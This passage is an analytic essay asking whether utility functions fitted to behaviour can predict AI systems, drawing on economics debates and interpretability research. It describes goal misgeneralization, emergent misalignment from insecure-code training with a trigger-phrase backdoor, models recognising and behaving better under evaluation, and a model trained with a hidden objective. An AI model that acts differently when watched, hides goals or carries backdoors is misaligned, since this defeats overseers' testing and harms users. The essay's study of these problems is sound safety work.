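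Gul and Pesendorfer's logical point holds for AI too. If the ideal-agent model only summarizes choices, it doesn't describe what happens inside a neural network, so nothing found there can refute it. But Camerer's practical reasons for looking inside are stronger for AI than for people. A brain scanner records a blurred signal from many thousands of cells, and nobody can put a person through exactly the same choice twice. Researchers with access to an AI system can record every number in the network as it chooses, change one, and run the choice again. They also have a greater need for this evidence, because many of the situations that worry them haven't happened yet. Their main difficulty is working out what the numbers represent, since there are billions of them and none are labeled.

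### Systems that surprised their trainers

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that a goal that fits all of a system's past behavior can fail to predict its behavior under new conditions. They trained a system to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, and the system learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the system often ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

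Before the change, an observer could have fitted two utility functions to the system's behavior, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. Both would have fit perfectly, so more testing on the same levels could not have distinguished them. Researchers call the failure after the change goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation, such as avoiding pits, but uses them for something its trainers didn't intend.

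Langosco and colleagues found something similar in a game that rewarded the system only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When keys became plentiful, the system kept collecting far more than it could use, as if it valued keys for their own sake.

These were small systems in simple games, and putting the coin in random places during training largely solved the first problem. But developers can only use this fix if they know which two things always occur together in training. That is easy to see with a coin and a wall, but there may be thousands of such pairs in the training data of a language model that learns from a large part of the internet.

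A small amount of additional training can also change a language model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answering programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user about the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions. The wider effect disappeared when the researchers kept the code the same but changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

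A utility function fitted to GPT-4o before this training would not have predicted its answers afterward. Even a thorough test of the new model could have missed the problem. In one version, Betley and colleagues trained the model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, and the model seemed normal unless that phrase triggered the hostile answers. Later studies produced the same broad effect with bad medical and risky financial advice, and in much smaller models.

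Some models can also tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as the more likely one 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

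If a system both recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, its test results can be badly misleading. Suppose it misbehaves 5 percent of the time when it takes a situation to be real and never when it suspects a test, and that it judges correctly nine times in ten, both in tests and in real use. In tests, it will misbehave in 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 percent of cases. In real use, it will misbehave in 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 percent, nine times as often. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate of the first rate more precise without bringing it closer to the second. This is close to Lucas's problem, since the system's behavior depends on what it takes the situation to be, and the tester is part of the situation.

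### Goals and planning errors

According to a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, even complete knowledge of a system's behavior would not reveal its goals. They explain behavior in terms of a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into actions and may do so badly. Their result implies that someone who sees only the actions cannot work out both.

Suppose an AI shopkeeper sells a drink for $3, but for $1 to anyone who complains. The drink costs the shop 50 cents. At least four explanations fit every sale. The AI might plan perfectly and want to please people who complain. It might want profit, but wrongly believe that complainers will never pay $3. It might have no goal and just follow a rule about complaints. Or it might want complainers to be unhappy, but always choose whatever serves this goal worst.

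A planner that minimizes utility can behave exactly like one that maximizes it. Suppose the low price for complainers has a utility of 1 and the high price has a utility of 0, and the planner picks the higher number. If the utilities are instead -1 and 0 and the planner picks the lower number, it still chooses the low price. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behavior and any goal, some planner would produce that behavior from that goal.

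Armstrong and Mindermann show, more surprisingly, that we can't settle on the right explanation of a system's behavior by preferring the simplest, as scientists usually do. Explanations in which the system plans perfectly, has no goal, or does the opposite of what it wants are all about as short as any explanation of the behavior can be. The explanation we would find plausible, with sensible goals and a realistic list of mistakes, is probably longer. To choose it, we need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and we can't get those from the behavior.

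The explanations matter for prediction because nobody knows what the shopkeeper would do in every possible situation. They also matter because developers want to change their systems. If the shopkeeper wants profit but is bad at planning, a successor with the same goal and better planning should stop giving discounts. If it wants to please complainers, a successor that plans better may give them free drinks.

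In practice, researchers assume a planner. Yamin and colleagues took the probability that a model stated as its belief, because the same decision can fit very different costs if the beliefs differ. They also assumed that the chance of choosing an action a falls as its expected loss L(a) rises, in proportion to

e^(−L(a)).

Under this assumption, an action whose expected loss is 1 higher than another's is chosen about 37 percent as often. To test how much errors in the beliefs would matter, the researchers added random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10 percent on average, and the typical cost ratios changed by at most 2.5 percent. This suggests that the ratios are robust to noise of this size, but it can't show that the models choose in this way. The researchers also acknowledge that their method describes behavior, not the mechanisms that produce it.

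### What researchers have found inside

Evidence about mechanisms might supply some of the missing assumptions. If part of the shopkeeper's network tracked how likely complainers were to leave, and raising or lowering that estimate changed the price, the second explanation would become much more plausible than the other three.

Researchers have done something like this with one of Langosco and colleagues' systems, a simulated mouse that had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In 2023 a group that included Turner found 11 places in the network that tracked the cheese's location. By changing a single number there, they could often draw the mouse toward a spot they chose. The mouse was also attracted to the corner, and which attraction was stronger depended on the maze, so neither "cheese" nor "corner" alone would have described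 its goal well.

Language models are far larger, but researchers have found traces of preferences in them too. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether they could recover their fitted utilities from a model's internal activity as it processed a description of an outcome. In larger models, a weighted sum of the activations came close to the fitted utilities. The researchers had chosen the weights to reproduce those utilities, so the result shows that the model contains the information. It doesn't show that the model uses the information when it chooses, or that the activations predict choices better than the fitted utilities do.

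Experiments that alter a model's internal activations can test whether those activations help cause its choices. In 2026 Anthropic reported patterns of activation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts such as bliss and hostility. The strength of these patterns as the model read about an activity was related to how much it preferred that activity, and when the researchers artificially strengthened a pattern, the preference shifted. This is evidence that the patterns help cause the choices. Because many patterns contribute, the picture is more complicated than a single scale of value.

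The clearest gains have come where behavior changes after further training. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied models like Betley's and found an internal pattern, which they called a "toxic persona," that was most active on text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced hostile answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Training on insecure code had strengthened a pattern that the model also used elsewhere, which helps explain why the training affected answers about other subjects.

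In the same year, Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, identified patterns inside a model for traits such as flattering the user and making up facts. Before training a model on a set of examples, they measured how strongly the examples expressed each pattern. The measurements predicted fairly well which traits would become stronger. The researchers could not have made this forecast from a utility function fitted to the original model's choices, because such a function contains no information about how training would change the model.

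Internal evidence can also help predict the behavior of systems that recognize tests. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, researchers suppressed internal patterns connected with the idea that a situation was artificial. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, so its ordinary test results may have somewhat overstated how well it would behave in situations it took to be real. A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity, but it can be a poor substitute. In the Google training run described earlier, the model mentioned shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them.

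Another experiment came close to Hausman's comparison between a test drive and an inspection. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective. It did whatever it predicted the scoring models used in training would rate highly, including things that users wouldn't want. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data identified the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The training data helped a great deal, so access to the internals doesn't fully explain the three teams' success, and four teams is a small sample.

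A defender of as-if models can answer that internal findings must also pass Friedman's test. A researcher who calls a pattern a "toxic persona" is guessing what it does, and the name may fit the examples she has examined but not others. The pattern may carry information that the network never uses, and strengthening it artificially may push the network into a state that would never occur in normal use. The only way to test the guess is to predict what the system will do next and check the result.

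This reply is correct, and the comparison with a mechanic strengthens it. A mechanic knows a cracked belt is a bad sign because many cracked belts have snapped. Researchers who look inside AI systems have no comparable record yet. They have examined few systems in detail, and developers replace those systems within months, so a sign that was reliable in one system may mean something else in the next.

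Hausman also judges theories by prediction, but he requires wide predictive success, including about things a theory's users don't care about for their own sake. The reply therefore doesn't restore Friedman's rule that assumptions are irrelevant. A claim that a system acts on a goal also predicts what researchers should find inside it and what should happen when they change it. Researchers can often check those predictions before the system meets the situation that worries them.

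For familiar, everyday choices, fitting a utility function takes less work than inspecting a model's internals and may predict just as well. It matters more which method predicts better under changed conditions, but researchers have rarely tested this. They could fit a utility function to a model's choices, record the model's internal patterns, and write down what each implies about its behavior after a new round of training or in a new role. Friedman judged theories by their predictions, so by his standard the method with the more accurate forecast would be better.
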